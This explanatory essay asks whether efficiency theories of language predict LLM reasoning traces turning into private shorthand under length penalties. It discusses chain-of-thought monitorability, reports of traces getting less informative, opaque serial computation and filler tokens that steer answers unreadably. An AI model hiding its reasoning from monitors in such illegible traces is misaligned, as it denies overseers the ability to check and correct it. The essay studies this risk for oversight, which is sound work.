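# Efficient-communication theories and the language of AI reasoning traces

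## Reasoning traces and the efficiency theories of language

Theories of efficient communication treat human language as a compromise between the speaker, who saves effort by saying less, and the listener, who needs enough to work out what the speaker meant. Linguists use this idea to explain why common words tend to be short and why people spread information across a sentence instead of concentrating it in one or two words.

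Many large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write out their working before they answer. They restate the problem, try a calculation, find a mistake and start again. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, is a new kind of text for the efficiency theories to explain. Developers who want to know how a model reached its answer depend on the trace's legibility, meaning how well a human or a different model can follow it. But the main reader of a trace is the model that wrote it, which uses the earlier lines to produce the later ones. The efficiency theories assume a speaker and a listener, so it is unclear what they predict when the main reader is also the writer.

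### How a model writes a trace and reads it back

A language model processes text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed list that the developer draws up before training. A token is often a whole common word, and otherwise a piece of a rarer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step, the network takes the text so far (the question plus whatever the model has already written) and computes a probability for every token on the list. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. Earlier tokens never change, so the model can correct a mistake only by writing more tokens.

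The network reads the trace back at each of these steps. For each earlier token, it stores numbers that represent the token in its context, and it uses them to compute the next token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, puts the main part of this store at 890 bytes per token for a model that handles texts of up to a million tokens. The reading can be selective. In the older model described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component scores the earlier tokens, and the network attends only to the 2,048 with the highest scores.

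The number of letters in a token doesn't affect how much computation it takes to write, because the network never handles letters. It receives the token's position in the list, looks up a row of numbers for that position and computes from those. If "therefore" is a single token, writing it takes as much computation as writing "so". An unusual abbreviation that the model can only spell out in three pieces takes three times as much. The model of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* uses 16 billion of the 552 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in its main network for each token it writes, and 8 billion for each token of input. Increasing the length of the text so far from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation for one more token by only a quarter.

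Predictability can affect speed, though. The same model uses speculative decoding, in which a small helper predicts several tokens ahead and the large network checks the predictions together. A run of predictable tokens therefore takes less time than a run of surprising ones, regardless of how many letters the tokens contain.

### How rewards reach the trace

Models learn to write long traces largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The training is outcome-based when the score rewards a correct final answer regardless of the trace. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose training was almost purely outcome-based. One part of the reward checked the answer, by comparing it with the known solution in mathematics or by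 running test cases on computer code. Another part, with equal weight, checked that the model had put its reasoning between two prescribed markers, but no part of the reward assessed the reasoning itself.

A score for the answer still affects every token of the trace. For each question, the model wrote 16 complete outputs. The training program scored each one, subtracted the group's average score and divided by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's "advantage", and the update applies it to every token of the output, including the trace. This makes tokens more probable if their output scored above average and less probable if it scored below. A phrase can therefore become more common because it helped the model reach the answer, or merely because it appeared in traces that succeeded for other reasons.

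Trained this way, DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its traces grew steadily longer, though it was not rewarded for length. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The only limit on length was a maximum of 32,768 tokens per output. When DeepSeek doubled this limit at training step 8,200, accuracy and length both jumped.

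Most later models are also trained with a length penalty, a part of the reward that falls as the trace gets longer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, classes it as a soft constraint because it discourages long traces without forbidding them. In the simplest version, set out in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a correct output of $\ell$ tokens earns $1 - \gamma\ell$, where $\gamma$ is a small constant, and an incorrect output earns 0.

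Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.0001 and a group contains one correct output of 1,000 tokens, one correct output of 3,000 tokens and two wrong ones. Their rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. Subtracting the average (and leaving out the division, as DeepSeek did by the time of *DeepSeek-V3.2*) gives advantages of +0.5, +0.3, −0.4 and −0.4. Training still reinforces the long correct trace, but less than the short one. If the question is easy and the other three outputs are all correct at 1,000 tokens, the average rises to 0.85 and the same 3,000-token trace gets −0.15. The penalty therefore discourages long correct traces on easy questions, but on hard ones training mostly still reinforces them, only less than shorter correct traces.

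*Think Dense, Not Long*, however, reports that simply adding a length penalty to the reward for correctness often lowers performance. The survey cites one explanation, which is that the penalty in long correct traces applies even to the tokens where the model was resolving a real uncertainty, while redundant tokens in short traces get a bonus.

DeepSeek's recent models turn the penalty into a dial. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used a different length penalty and a different maximum length for each of three reasoning modes. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* the prompt states an effort level $b$ between 1 and 100, and the reward loses

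$$\min\left\{C_{\max},\; k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\},$$

where $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $L_{\text{norm}}$ a reference length and $C_{\max}$ a cap on the deduction. The coefficient $k(b)$ shrinks exponentially as the requested effort rises. DeepSeek also works out what a model under this penalty should do: keep writing until the next token adds no more to its chance of solving the problem than $k(b)/L_{\text{norm}}$, which is the price of a token. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 lengthened the average response on AIME 2026 from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. On the harder problems of MathArena Apex 2025 it went from 29,100 to 86,100, and accuracy from 25.3% to 65.6%.

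Pressure on length can also arise by accident. When a model generates many outputs in parallel, the short ones finish first and fill the early training batches, which biases training towards short outputs. DeepSeek discards some of these early outputs to prevent this bias.

Of the rewards described so far, only the language-consistency reward depends at all on whether a person could read the trace, and it does so only a little. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeek-R1* to stop the model from mixing languages. It equals the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language, so if the target is English, a trace with 950 English words out of 1,000 scores 0.95. DeepSeek found that this reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks but kept it for the sake of human readers. A trace can still score well without being readable, since English words used in a private sense count as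 English. Two other parts of training also pushed DeepSeek-R1 towards ordinary prose: several thousand example traces in a conversational style at the start, and a safety reward that covered the trace as well as the answer.

By the end of 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* listed a rule-based outcome reward, a length penalty and a language-consistency reward together for reasoning tasks. DeepSeek also trained a variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with a reduced length penalty to see the effect of longer thinking.

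### Surprisal and entropy

The efficiency theories measure information by improbability. The surprisal of a unit of text is the negative logarithm of its probability given what came before:

$$s(u_n) = -\log_2 p(u_n \mid u_1, \dots, u_{n-1}).$$

With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A unit that was certain to occur has a surprisal of zero. Entropy is the expected surprisal of the next unit before it is known.

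Suppose that at some point in a trace a model gives "so" a probability of 1/2, "then" 1/4, "but" 1/8 and "wait" 1/8. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Weighting each by its probability gives the entropy:

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits}.$$

If the model then writes "wait", the surprisal at that position is 3 bits, though the entropy there was 1.75 bits. The gap can be much wider. If a model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits, but the surprisal of the unlikely token is 6.6 bits.

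Information density is the amount of surprisal or entropy per unit of text, so the term is unclear unless the measure and unit are specified. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) measures surprisal per word in human sentences. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) uses entropy per token, averaged over each step of a trace, with blank lines separating the steps.

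### Least effort and the length of words

The American linguist George Kingsley Zipf argued in 1949 that people arrange their behaviour, including speech, to save effort. In conversation, this principle of least effort creates a conflict, because speakers would work least with a few short words that each cover many meanings, while listeners would work least if every meaning had its own word. In *How Efficiency Shapes Human Language*, Gibson, Futrell and colleagues restate the idea in terms of information theory. They call a code efficient if messages get through with minimal average effort by sender and receiver, which is usually measured by the length of the message.

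Zipf's law of abbreviation, the finding that more frequent words tend to be shorter (as with "the" and "accordion"), has held up well. Petrini, Casas-i-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths*, confirmed it in recorded speech, measuring length in seconds, for 46 languages from 14 families, and also in written text. Their sample leans towards Indo-European languages, and a few of the corpora are tiny (the Panjabi one has 98 words). They also ran a more direct test. If lengths were assigned to words at random, the average word in running text would be as long as the average entry in the language's word list. In real languages, it is systematically shorter.

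Zipf is also known for a different regularity, the rank-frequency law. When the words of a language are ranked from most to least common, the probability of the word at rank $i$ falls roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ near 1, so the tenth word is about a tenth as common as the first. This law does not involve word length. Shuffling the spellings of English words, so that "accordion" meant "the" and "the" meant "accordion", would leave the rank-frequency curve unchanged but break the law of abbreviation. Ferrer-i-Cancho, Bentz and Seguin (2019), in *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws*, derive both laws from a common root, but the rank-frequency law also requires the maximum entropy principle. A trace that follows the rank-frequency law is therefore not evidence of abbreviation.

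Coding theory shows why short forms for frequent meanings save effort, and how much they save. For example, a sender who can use only the symbols 0 and 1 might need to express four meanings with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The table gives four ways of assigning codes to these meanings.

| Probability of the meaning | One code for everything | Distinct codes | Codes that need no spaces | Equal lengths |
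|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 01 |
| 1/8 | 0 | 00 | 110 | 10 |
| 1/8 | 0 | 01 | 111 | 11 |
| Average symbols per meaning | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2 |

Codes of equal length use 2 symbols for every meaning. Lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 use 1.75 on average, and a reader can still separate the codes without spaces. For example, 0110 can only be 0 followed by 110. Each length equals the surprisal of its meaning, so the average length equals the entropy, 1.75 bits. *Compression and the origins of Zipf's law of abbreviation* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, Bentz and Seguin, 2015) gives the best length for a code of this kind as the negative logarithm of the meaning's probability, rounded up to a whole number where necessary. The savings depend on giving shorter codes to more probable meanings. Assigning the same four codes in reverse order would raise the average to 2.625 symbols,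 which is worse than equal lengths.

The codes in the two columns with fewer symbols leave the reader unsure what the sender meant. With distinct codes but no spaces, 00 could be the third meaning or the first one twice. With one code for everything, the sender uses a single symbol and the reader learns nothing. So only the reader's needs keep the sender from using one symbol for everything.

In an optimal code, a word's length should correlate more strongly with its probability in context than with its raw frequency, because a listener needs little signal to recognize a word they already expect. Gibson and colleagues report that this holds across a range of languages, and that speakers are more likely to shorten "chimpanzee" to "chimp" when the context makes the word predictable.

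Sceptics have long used random typing to question whether the law of abbreviation proves that anyone is saving effort. A monkey that hits letter keys and the space bar at random produces "words" of which the short ones are the most frequent, although it has no listener and is not trying to save effort. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues replied in 2015 that random typing is a poor model of language, because its word frequencies do not match real ones and it makes a word's probability depend only on its spelling. In 2019 the same three researchers showed that random typing itself amounts to an optimal code. Their mathematics is good, but part of the objection still holds. A text can show the pattern of an efficient code even if its producer never traded anything off, so a match with the law does not show what produced the match.

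### Even spreading of information

Uniform information density is the hypothesis that speakers spread information evenly over an utterance, which makes it easier for listeners to process. Its literature goes back to a 1980 article by August Fenk and Gertraud Fenk, and to 2007 work by Roger Levy and T. Florian Jaeger on how speakers use optional words. For example, a speaker who says "the book that I bought" instead of "the book I bought" spreads the same information over one more word.

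The hypothesis needs an assumption about effort. If the trouble of processing a word were simply proportional to its surprisal, then every way of distributing a fixed number of bits would come to the same total, and evenness would gain nothing. Meister and colleagues therefore write the effort for an utterance of $N$ units as

$$\text{Effort}(u) \propto \sum_{n=1}^{N} s(u_n)^k + c \cdot N, \qquad k > 1,\; c > 0.$$

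The exponent makes surprising units disproportionately hard, and $c$ adds a fixed amount for each unit. With $k = 2$, eight bits split over four units as 2, 2, 2, 2 give a total of $4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16$ before the length term, while a split of 5, 1, 1, 1 gives $25 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 28$. Moving one bit from the 5-bit unit to a 1-bit unit removes 9 from the total and adds only 3. Such transfers keep lowering the total until every unit carries the same number of bits.

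The length term keeps a speaker from spreading a message over ever more units. When $k = 2$, the formula gives a total of $64/N + cN$ for eight bits spread evenly over $N$ units. With $c = 4$, the total is 40 for two units, 32 for four and 40 again for eight, so the best choice is four units of 2 bits, which has the lowest total. For $k = 2$, the best number of bits per unit is always the square root of $c$, however much information the message carries. The formula therefore predicts a preferred rate of information as well as a smooth one. This fits the common reading of the hypothesis, in which speakers try to use a channel of limited capacity fully without overloading it.

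The argument depends on $k$ being above 1, which is uncertain for human readers. *A Cross-Linguistic Pressure for Uniform Information Density in Word Order* (2023) notes that most studies find effort directly proportional to surprisal, though some evidence suggests it rises more steeply. If $k$ were exactly 1, only the length term would differ between phrasings, and the best policy would be to express the message in as few units as possible.

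"Even" also has two senses, and a sequence can be even in one but not the other. A sequence is globally uniform if every unit stays close to the average, and locally uniform if neighbouring units differ little. The sequences 1, 1, 3, 3 and 1, 3, 1, 3 stray equally far from their average of 2 bits, but the first is much smoother because it changes only once.

### Producer, reader and noise

Both theories assume that longer messages burden the producer. For Zipf's speaker the burden is the effort of articulation, and in the uniform-density formula it is a penalty of $c$ per unit. A model in training faces a length penalty only if its reward includes one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had none, and its traces grew longer and longer. For the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the reward deducts an amount per token, up to a cap, at a rate that depends on the requested effort. Neither model is penalized for the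 number of letters, the unit in which linguists usually state the law of abbreviation.

These theories also assume a reader who is not the producer and has limited capacity. In the coding example, this reader is the reason for using 1.75 symbols where 1 would do. In the uniform-density formula, the exponent $k$ represents the extra difficulty a surprising word causes the reader. Gwak and colleagues apply that formula to traces by analogy with speech, with reasoning steps in place of words. The analogy is weak here because a network does the same amount of arithmetic to process a surprising token as an expected one. Networks do have limits, such as the 2,048 earlier tokens that the model in *DeepSeek-V3.2* attends to at a time, but these apply to the number of tokens, regardless of how surprising each one is.

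The remaining ingredient is noise, which the theories allow for but don't always require. Gibson and colleagues count a loud room, slips of the tongue and an inattentive listener as noise. Redundancy protects a message against all of these but makes it longer. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues use this conflict to explain why some animals' calls break the law of abbreviation, which generally holds in short-range communication. A trace has almost no noise of this sort, because the model reads back exactly the tokens it wrote. Chance does enter earlier, when the software draws each token. It occasionally picks an unlikely one, and the rest of the trace has to build on it.

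A model reads its trace with the same parameters that produced it and with the question still in its context. If the speaker is also the listener, which of these theories' reasons for short words and evenly spread information still apply?

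## The view that traces will become shorthand

On one view, training will turn reasoning traces into shorthand, meaning writing that drops or shortens words the intended reader can restore. The speaker's reason to be brief remains, because a length penalty discourages extra tokens, but most of the listener's needs disappear, because a model writing for itself should need to spell out very little. Since the intended reader is the model itself, the result could be a private code that people can't read.

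The best-known published warning is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere. It argues that outcome-based training "might no longer incentivise legibility", because earlier training relied almost entirely on text that humans had written or judged and outcome-based training does not. It also warns that a length penalty "might cause a model to shortcut important reasoning steps", but it does not predict that traces will become a code. The shorthand view combines these two concerns, but skipping a step is different from abbreviating it. Someone who learned the code could recover an abbreviated step from the trace, but not a skipped one.

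OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the clearest statement from an AI lab that year, describes a model that skips writing out some of its reasoning. It reports that Astra's traces are shorter, less informative and more often empty than those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks Astra has less need to write out its reasoning and less tendency to do so. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on the traces, and it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor. These reports show traces becoming less useful to outside readers, but they are not evidence of a code.

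### How a length penalty could produce a code

The argument starts from the expense of generating tokens, which gives developers a financial reason to penalize length. Under the simple reward described earlier, $1 - \gamma\ell$, the shorter of two correct traces always scores higher. Suppose a model uses a six-token phrase five times in one trace, but in other traces on the same question happens to write a two-token label instead. The label saves 20 tokens, which adds 0.002 to the reward if $\gamma$ is 0.0001.

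A difference of 0.002 is tiny compared with the difference between a right and a wrong answer, but it can still affect training. If the model solves a question half the time, its rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.5. It takes roughly 125,000 outputs with the label, and as many without it, for the label's advantage to equal the typical chance difference between the two averages. If the model always solves the question, its rewards vary only with length. If lengths have a standard deviation of 500 tokens, or 0.05 in reward, about 1,250 outputs of each kind are enough. Over millions of problems, training could therefore reinforce a saving too small to notice in a single trace, and it would do so fastest on easy questions.

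No outside reader limits this shortening. A person who coins an abbreviation in conversation soon finds out if the listener does not understand it. In outcome-based training, a shortened form only has to let the same model read it and still reach the right answer. The same parameters write and read the trace, so each update changes both abilities together. A shortened form can therefore rely on any association stored in those parameters, however obscure it would be to someone else.

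In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) found that the best-performing models' traces rank among the least legible. They also found that reward models, the networks developers train to score outputs, don't inherently score legible traces higher. One would expect both results if nothing in training protects legibility. But they don't show that length pressure caused the low legibility, because the best models differ from the others in many ways besides their length penalties.

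However, a model learns to predict an enormous amount of human text before any reinforcement learning, and Korbak and colleagues think this gives it a strong "natural language prior", a tendency to use words in a trace roughly as people do. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen things the model already writes now and then, so it would have to move the model from English to an ideal code through small changes, such as a dropped article or a clipped word. Each change would have to be useful enough on its own to be reinforced.

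### When a shorter form pays

Suppose a phrase takes $L$ tokens, a label for it takes $s$, and introducing the label ("call this...") takes $d$. Over $n$ uses, the label saves tokens if

$$n(L - s) > d.$$

If a phrase is six tokens long, its label is two, and introducing the label takes eight, then the phrase and the label take the same total number of tokens over two uses, and the label saves tokens from the third use on.

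| Uses in the trace | Full phrase | Label introduced in the trace | Label learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 14 | 6 |
| 10 | 60 | 28 | 20 |

The last column matters most for the shorthand view. If the model has learned during training what a label stands for, it can leave out the introduction and save four tokens from the first use. This is also the worst case for a human reader, because the trace doesn't define the label and the definition exists only in the model's parameters.

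Shorthand can save a limited number of tokens. Many of the most common words are already single tokens, so the model can save on them only by leaving them out. Labels can save tokens only by replacing long technical terms, names that split into several tokens, and stock phrases.

Errors also limit the use of shorthand. Ten uses of the introduced label save 32 tokens, or 0.0032 in reward at the same $\gamma$. If a correct trace earns about 0.9, one extra wrong answer in roughly 280 traces cancels the saving. The listener's side of the old trade-off therefore still matters to some extent. Under a mild length penalty, training will favor the full phrase over a label that the model itself sometimes misreads, perhaps because two phrases have similar labels.

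A harsh length penalty can reward a model for writing less even when its accuracy falls. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a small model lost 0.005 of reward per token. Its average response to the school mathematics problems of GSM8K fell from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, while its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy minus the penalty still rose, from about 0.15 to 0.21. The model could have kept its accuracy by finding a compact code, but it didn't find one in 50 training steps, and simply writing less was enough to raise the reward.

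Omitting text is easier than developing shorthand, because deleting one 30-token sentence saves more tokens than using a learned label seven times and requires no new convention. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) describes the usual course of training with a length penalty. At first, shorter responses tend to be the correct ones, and the penalty mostly removes filler. As training continues, this link weakens and further shortening interferes with accuracy. The shorthand view is most plausible at that later point, when the filler is gone and a model under continuing pressure must either lose accuracy or find a denser way to write what remains.

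### Reasoning as lossy compression

Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026) treat the pressure on traces more formally in *Reasoning as Compression*. They describe a trace as lossy compression, which throws away detail that doesn't matter for some purpose, as JPEG does with a photograph. For a trace, the purpose is getting the answer right.

They start from the information bottleneck, an older method for finding a summary $Z$ of some input $X$ that keeps what is relevant to a target $Y$. It uses mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The summary should have a small $I(X;Z)$ and a large $I(Y;Z)$. They take $X$ to be the prompt, $Z$ the trace and $Y$ the answer.

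The older method assumes that the summary is the only route from the input to the target. A language model breaks this assumption because it can still read the prompt when it writes the answer. A trace that copies out the question would get credit for information the model already has. Massoli and colleagues therefore use a conditional version, which minimizes

$$I(X;Z) - \mu\, I(Y;Z \mid X).$$

The second term counts only what the trace contributes to the answer given the prompt, and $\mu$ sets the term's weight. If a question gives a train's departure time and the length of its journey, repeating them adds nothing to the term, but converting 85 minutes into an hour and 25 minutes can add something if it makes the right arrival time more likely.

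Taken literally, the formula implies that the trace adds no information for an ideal reasoner on such questions, because the departure time and the journey length already determine the arrival time. The trace adds information only for a reader that can't work out the answer immediately. In practice, the researchers avoid this problem by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This measures whether the trace helped this particular model, which is the relevant question, but it is quite different from information in the textbook sense.

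For the first term, they price each token by its surprisal under a frozen base model $Q$, which has learned from general text and doesn't see the prompt. The full reward is

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} + \beta \sum_t \log Q(z_t \mid z_{<t}),$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is the reward for accuracy, $z_t$ is the token at position $t$, $z_{<t}$ is the trace before it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each logarithm is negative or zero, so a surprising token costs more than a predictable one.

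An ordinary length penalty is the special case in which $Q$ gives every token on the model's list the same probability. Each token then counts for the same number of bits, the base-2 logarithm of the size of the list. With a list of 131,072 tokens, that is 17 bits, whether the token is "the" or a rare surname. Massoli and colleagues call this a "flat tax".

Whether shorthand saves bits depends heavily on how they are counted. At the flat rate of 17 bits per token, the six-token phrase takes 102 bits and its two-token label takes 34. Now suppose that under $Q$ the phrase's first token is moderately surprising, at 6 bits, and the other five are easy to predict, at 1 bit each. The phrase then takes 11 bits. If the label is an odd string whose two tokens take 10 bits each, it takes 20 bits, more than the phrase. The gap would probably narrow with repetition, because $Q$ conditions on the earlier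 part of the trace, which makes a repeated label more predictable. But a private convention takes many bits on its first appearance, which is where the flat rate favours it most.

The researchers tested this on small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. One of them, DeepScaleR-1.5B, had the following averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per trace |
|---|---|---|
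| No further compression | 44.8% | 6,747 |
| Penalty for missing a target length | 39.7% | 2,334 |
| Surprisal price from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mild | 46.3% | 5,101 |
| Surprisal price from a 7-billion-parameter model | 44.7% | 3,370 |

The model with the target-length penalty wrote much shorter traces than the others, so comparing its accuracy with theirs isn't a fair test of the two kinds of penalty. A better comparison matched models for average length to within about 1% (7% in the stronger-compression case). Massoli and colleagues report accuracy gains over the flat penalty of 3.9 and 2.8 percentage points for two versions of DeepScaleR-1.5B, and 1.6 points for another model. Some individual gains are no larger than the statistical error, particularly on competition exams with only 30 questions, but the mild setting improved accuracy in 25 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark.

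The last row of the table fits poorly with the shorthand view. The trace shrank by half with almost no loss of accuracy, under a training penalty that was high for unusual wording. In the traces that the researchers inspected, training had removed conversational padding, repeated checks and statements of the obvious. Ordinary prose evidently contained a lot of unnecessary text, which a model can remove long before it needs a code.

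The flat penalty didn't even remove all the redundancy from the traces. In the most accurate DeepScaleR model trained that way, Massoli and colleagues counted 12.2 markers of redundancy per 1,000 tokens, compared with 7.5 under the surprisal-based penalty. These were small models under a fairly gentle penalty, and a frontier developer can train for far longer. Still, a developer who worries about private codes could change how tokens are penalized without giving up on shorter traces.

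### Notations and languages

People often invent notation to solve hard problems, but they regularly manage without inventing a new language. Calculus brought new symbols for derivatives and integrals, which mathematicians have used within sentences in Latin, French or English. Lojban, a language designed to be less ambiguous than natural ones, has played no part in any important scientific discovery. Sceptics conclude that a new language is a poor tool for solving problems, and that a capable model has little reason to develop one. Shorter words don't help with finding the next idea, which is much of the difficulty in a proof.

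The reply is that a language can change without anyone designing a new one. Latin became French without anyone planning it, because speakers in separate places made small changes until, after enough generations, they could no longer understand one another. A person who wants a new language has to design and learn it, which takes great effort, but a network's use of words can shift as a side effect of every update to its parameters. People also have to keep talking to other people, which keeps their private habits in check. Outcome-based training places no such constraint on a model. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models fine-tuned with outcome-based rewards drifted away from legible English.

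This answers the claim that a new language would need a designer, but it doesn't establish the shorthand view. Drift alone doesn't push language in any particular direction. A word can change its meaning without getting shorter, and an odd new expression can take more tokens than the one it replaced. The shorthand view depends on length pressure selecting the changes that save tokens. If traces become strange without saving tokens, that would be evidence for drift and against shorthand.

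The objection is weaker than it seems, because a notation may be enough to make a trace unreadable. If 20 technical phrases in an English paragraph were replaced with undefined two-token labels, the grammar would still be English and nobody would call it a new language, but a person trying to check the reasoning couldn't follow it. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward wouldn't prevent this if the labels were English words. The sceptics are probably right that models won't develop a complete new language to save tokens. But a private vocabulary within English is much easier to develop, and the break-even calculation shows that it can save tokens overall.

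### Predictions for abbreviation, density and training

If the view is right, abbreviation should depend on an expression's length in tokens, not letters. Frequent expressions that are several tokens long should shrink most, while one-token words should stay as they are or disappear. Labels that the model defines within a trace should mostly stand for things it mentions at least three times, if the token counts are like those in the example. Most importantly, the same model should abbreviate more when trained with a length penalty than without one, and more under a strong penalty than a weak one.

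If traces become shorthand, surprisal per token should rise when measured with a frozen copy of the model from before the training. The trained model is unsuitable for this measurement because, if it always uses the same label in the same place, it will give that label a probability near 1 and so almost no surprisal. The same label may have high surprisal under the earlier copy. In the extreme case, a perfect code under training that penalizes every token equally would use all 131,072 tokens equally often and unpredictably. Each token would carry 17 bits, and the trace would look like random text to anyone without the key. Short of that extreme, the view gives little basis for predicting whether the information will be evenly spread.

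If this view is right, training should first remove padding, then remove words that any reader could restore, and finally introduce private labels. Accuracy should not drop as the number of tokens per solved problem falls. The traces should become harder for other models to follow, but expanding the labels into full phrases should make the traces readable again. If expanding them doesn't help because steps are missing, the length penalty has led the model to omit steps rather than write them in shorthand.

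## The view that a trace is computation, not communication

The shorthand view, like the efficiency theories, treats a trace as communication between a speaker and a listener, but assumes a listener who needs to be told less. Another view treats the trace as computation, not communication. On this view, a model solves the problem by writing the trace, so the trace's form should depend on the problem.

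Gwak and colleagues make this argument about information density. Speakers assume a listener and spread information evenly to avoid overloading them. A model working on a problem usually has no such audience, and its trace follows the phases of solving the problem. At first the model explores, and entropy is high because many continuations are plausible. Then it consolidates its findings, and finally it commits to an answer with almost no uncertainty left. Entropy per step should therefore vary a lot over a good trace but change little from one step to the next. In a bad trace, on this account, entropy fluctuates without any phases.

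Gwak and colleagues offer this conjecture to explain their measurements, and they acknowledge that they don't connect it to how a network generates text. Research on what these networks can compute provides much of that connection.

### Serial work and written steps

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass the numbers for each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use results only from the layers below it, at its own position and earlier ones. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom for more processing only if the network turns it into a token, which the next pass takes as input.

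*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest computation a model can do between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, it gives an upper bound of $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ simple operations in sequence, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the bound for a single pass, but every token the model writes allows another pass that builds on the last. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) likewise describes the depth between written tokens as proportional to the number of layers.

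Suppose someone rearranges a row of five cups $n$ times. To find where each cup ends up, a person would write down the order after each rearrangement, which turns one hard question into $n$ easy ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that transformers also gain from writing down intermediate steps. The paper compares transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output.

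A transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can, if it answers immediately, solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, and the cup problem is not one of them. If it first writes $T$ tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ gates can, provided that the list of numbers representing each token grows slightly with the length of the text. For the cups, a number of tokens proportional to $n$ is enough. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the cup problem and two other tasks that seem to require serial work. A few layers were enough when the networks wrote out steps, but networks that didn't needed great depth or failed.

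The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. It also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a deep network may still track a short series of rearrangements in a single pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys later results. If numerical precision grows slowly with the input, transformers that answer without a trace stay within a somewhat larger class called TC⁰, whose circuits still have fixed depth but can also take majority votes. A trace whose length grows only logarithmically with the input's length doesn't take them beyond TC⁰. With a trace of polynomial length, an idealized transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Researchers believe this class is much larger than TC⁰ but haven't proved it.

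### What blank tokens can do

If a token is useful for the computation it allows, its wording might not matter. Researchers test this by placing filler tokens, such as a row of dots or "1 2 3 4 5", between the question and the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts that in early tests, commercial models gained nothing when dots replaced their reasoning, and the small transformers in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) learned to use filler only with training designed for the task.

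Larger models now benefit without such training. Brauer and colleagues measured the accuracy of two open models that had to answer without reasoning in words.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add two remembered facts | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

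Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, because the model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. The researchers also copied the numbers that the network had stored for the dots from one question's run into another's. On sums that differed only in the remembered fact, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the second run's candidates, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer. The numbers stored for the dots therefore influence the answer, even though a person can't read anything in the dots themselves.

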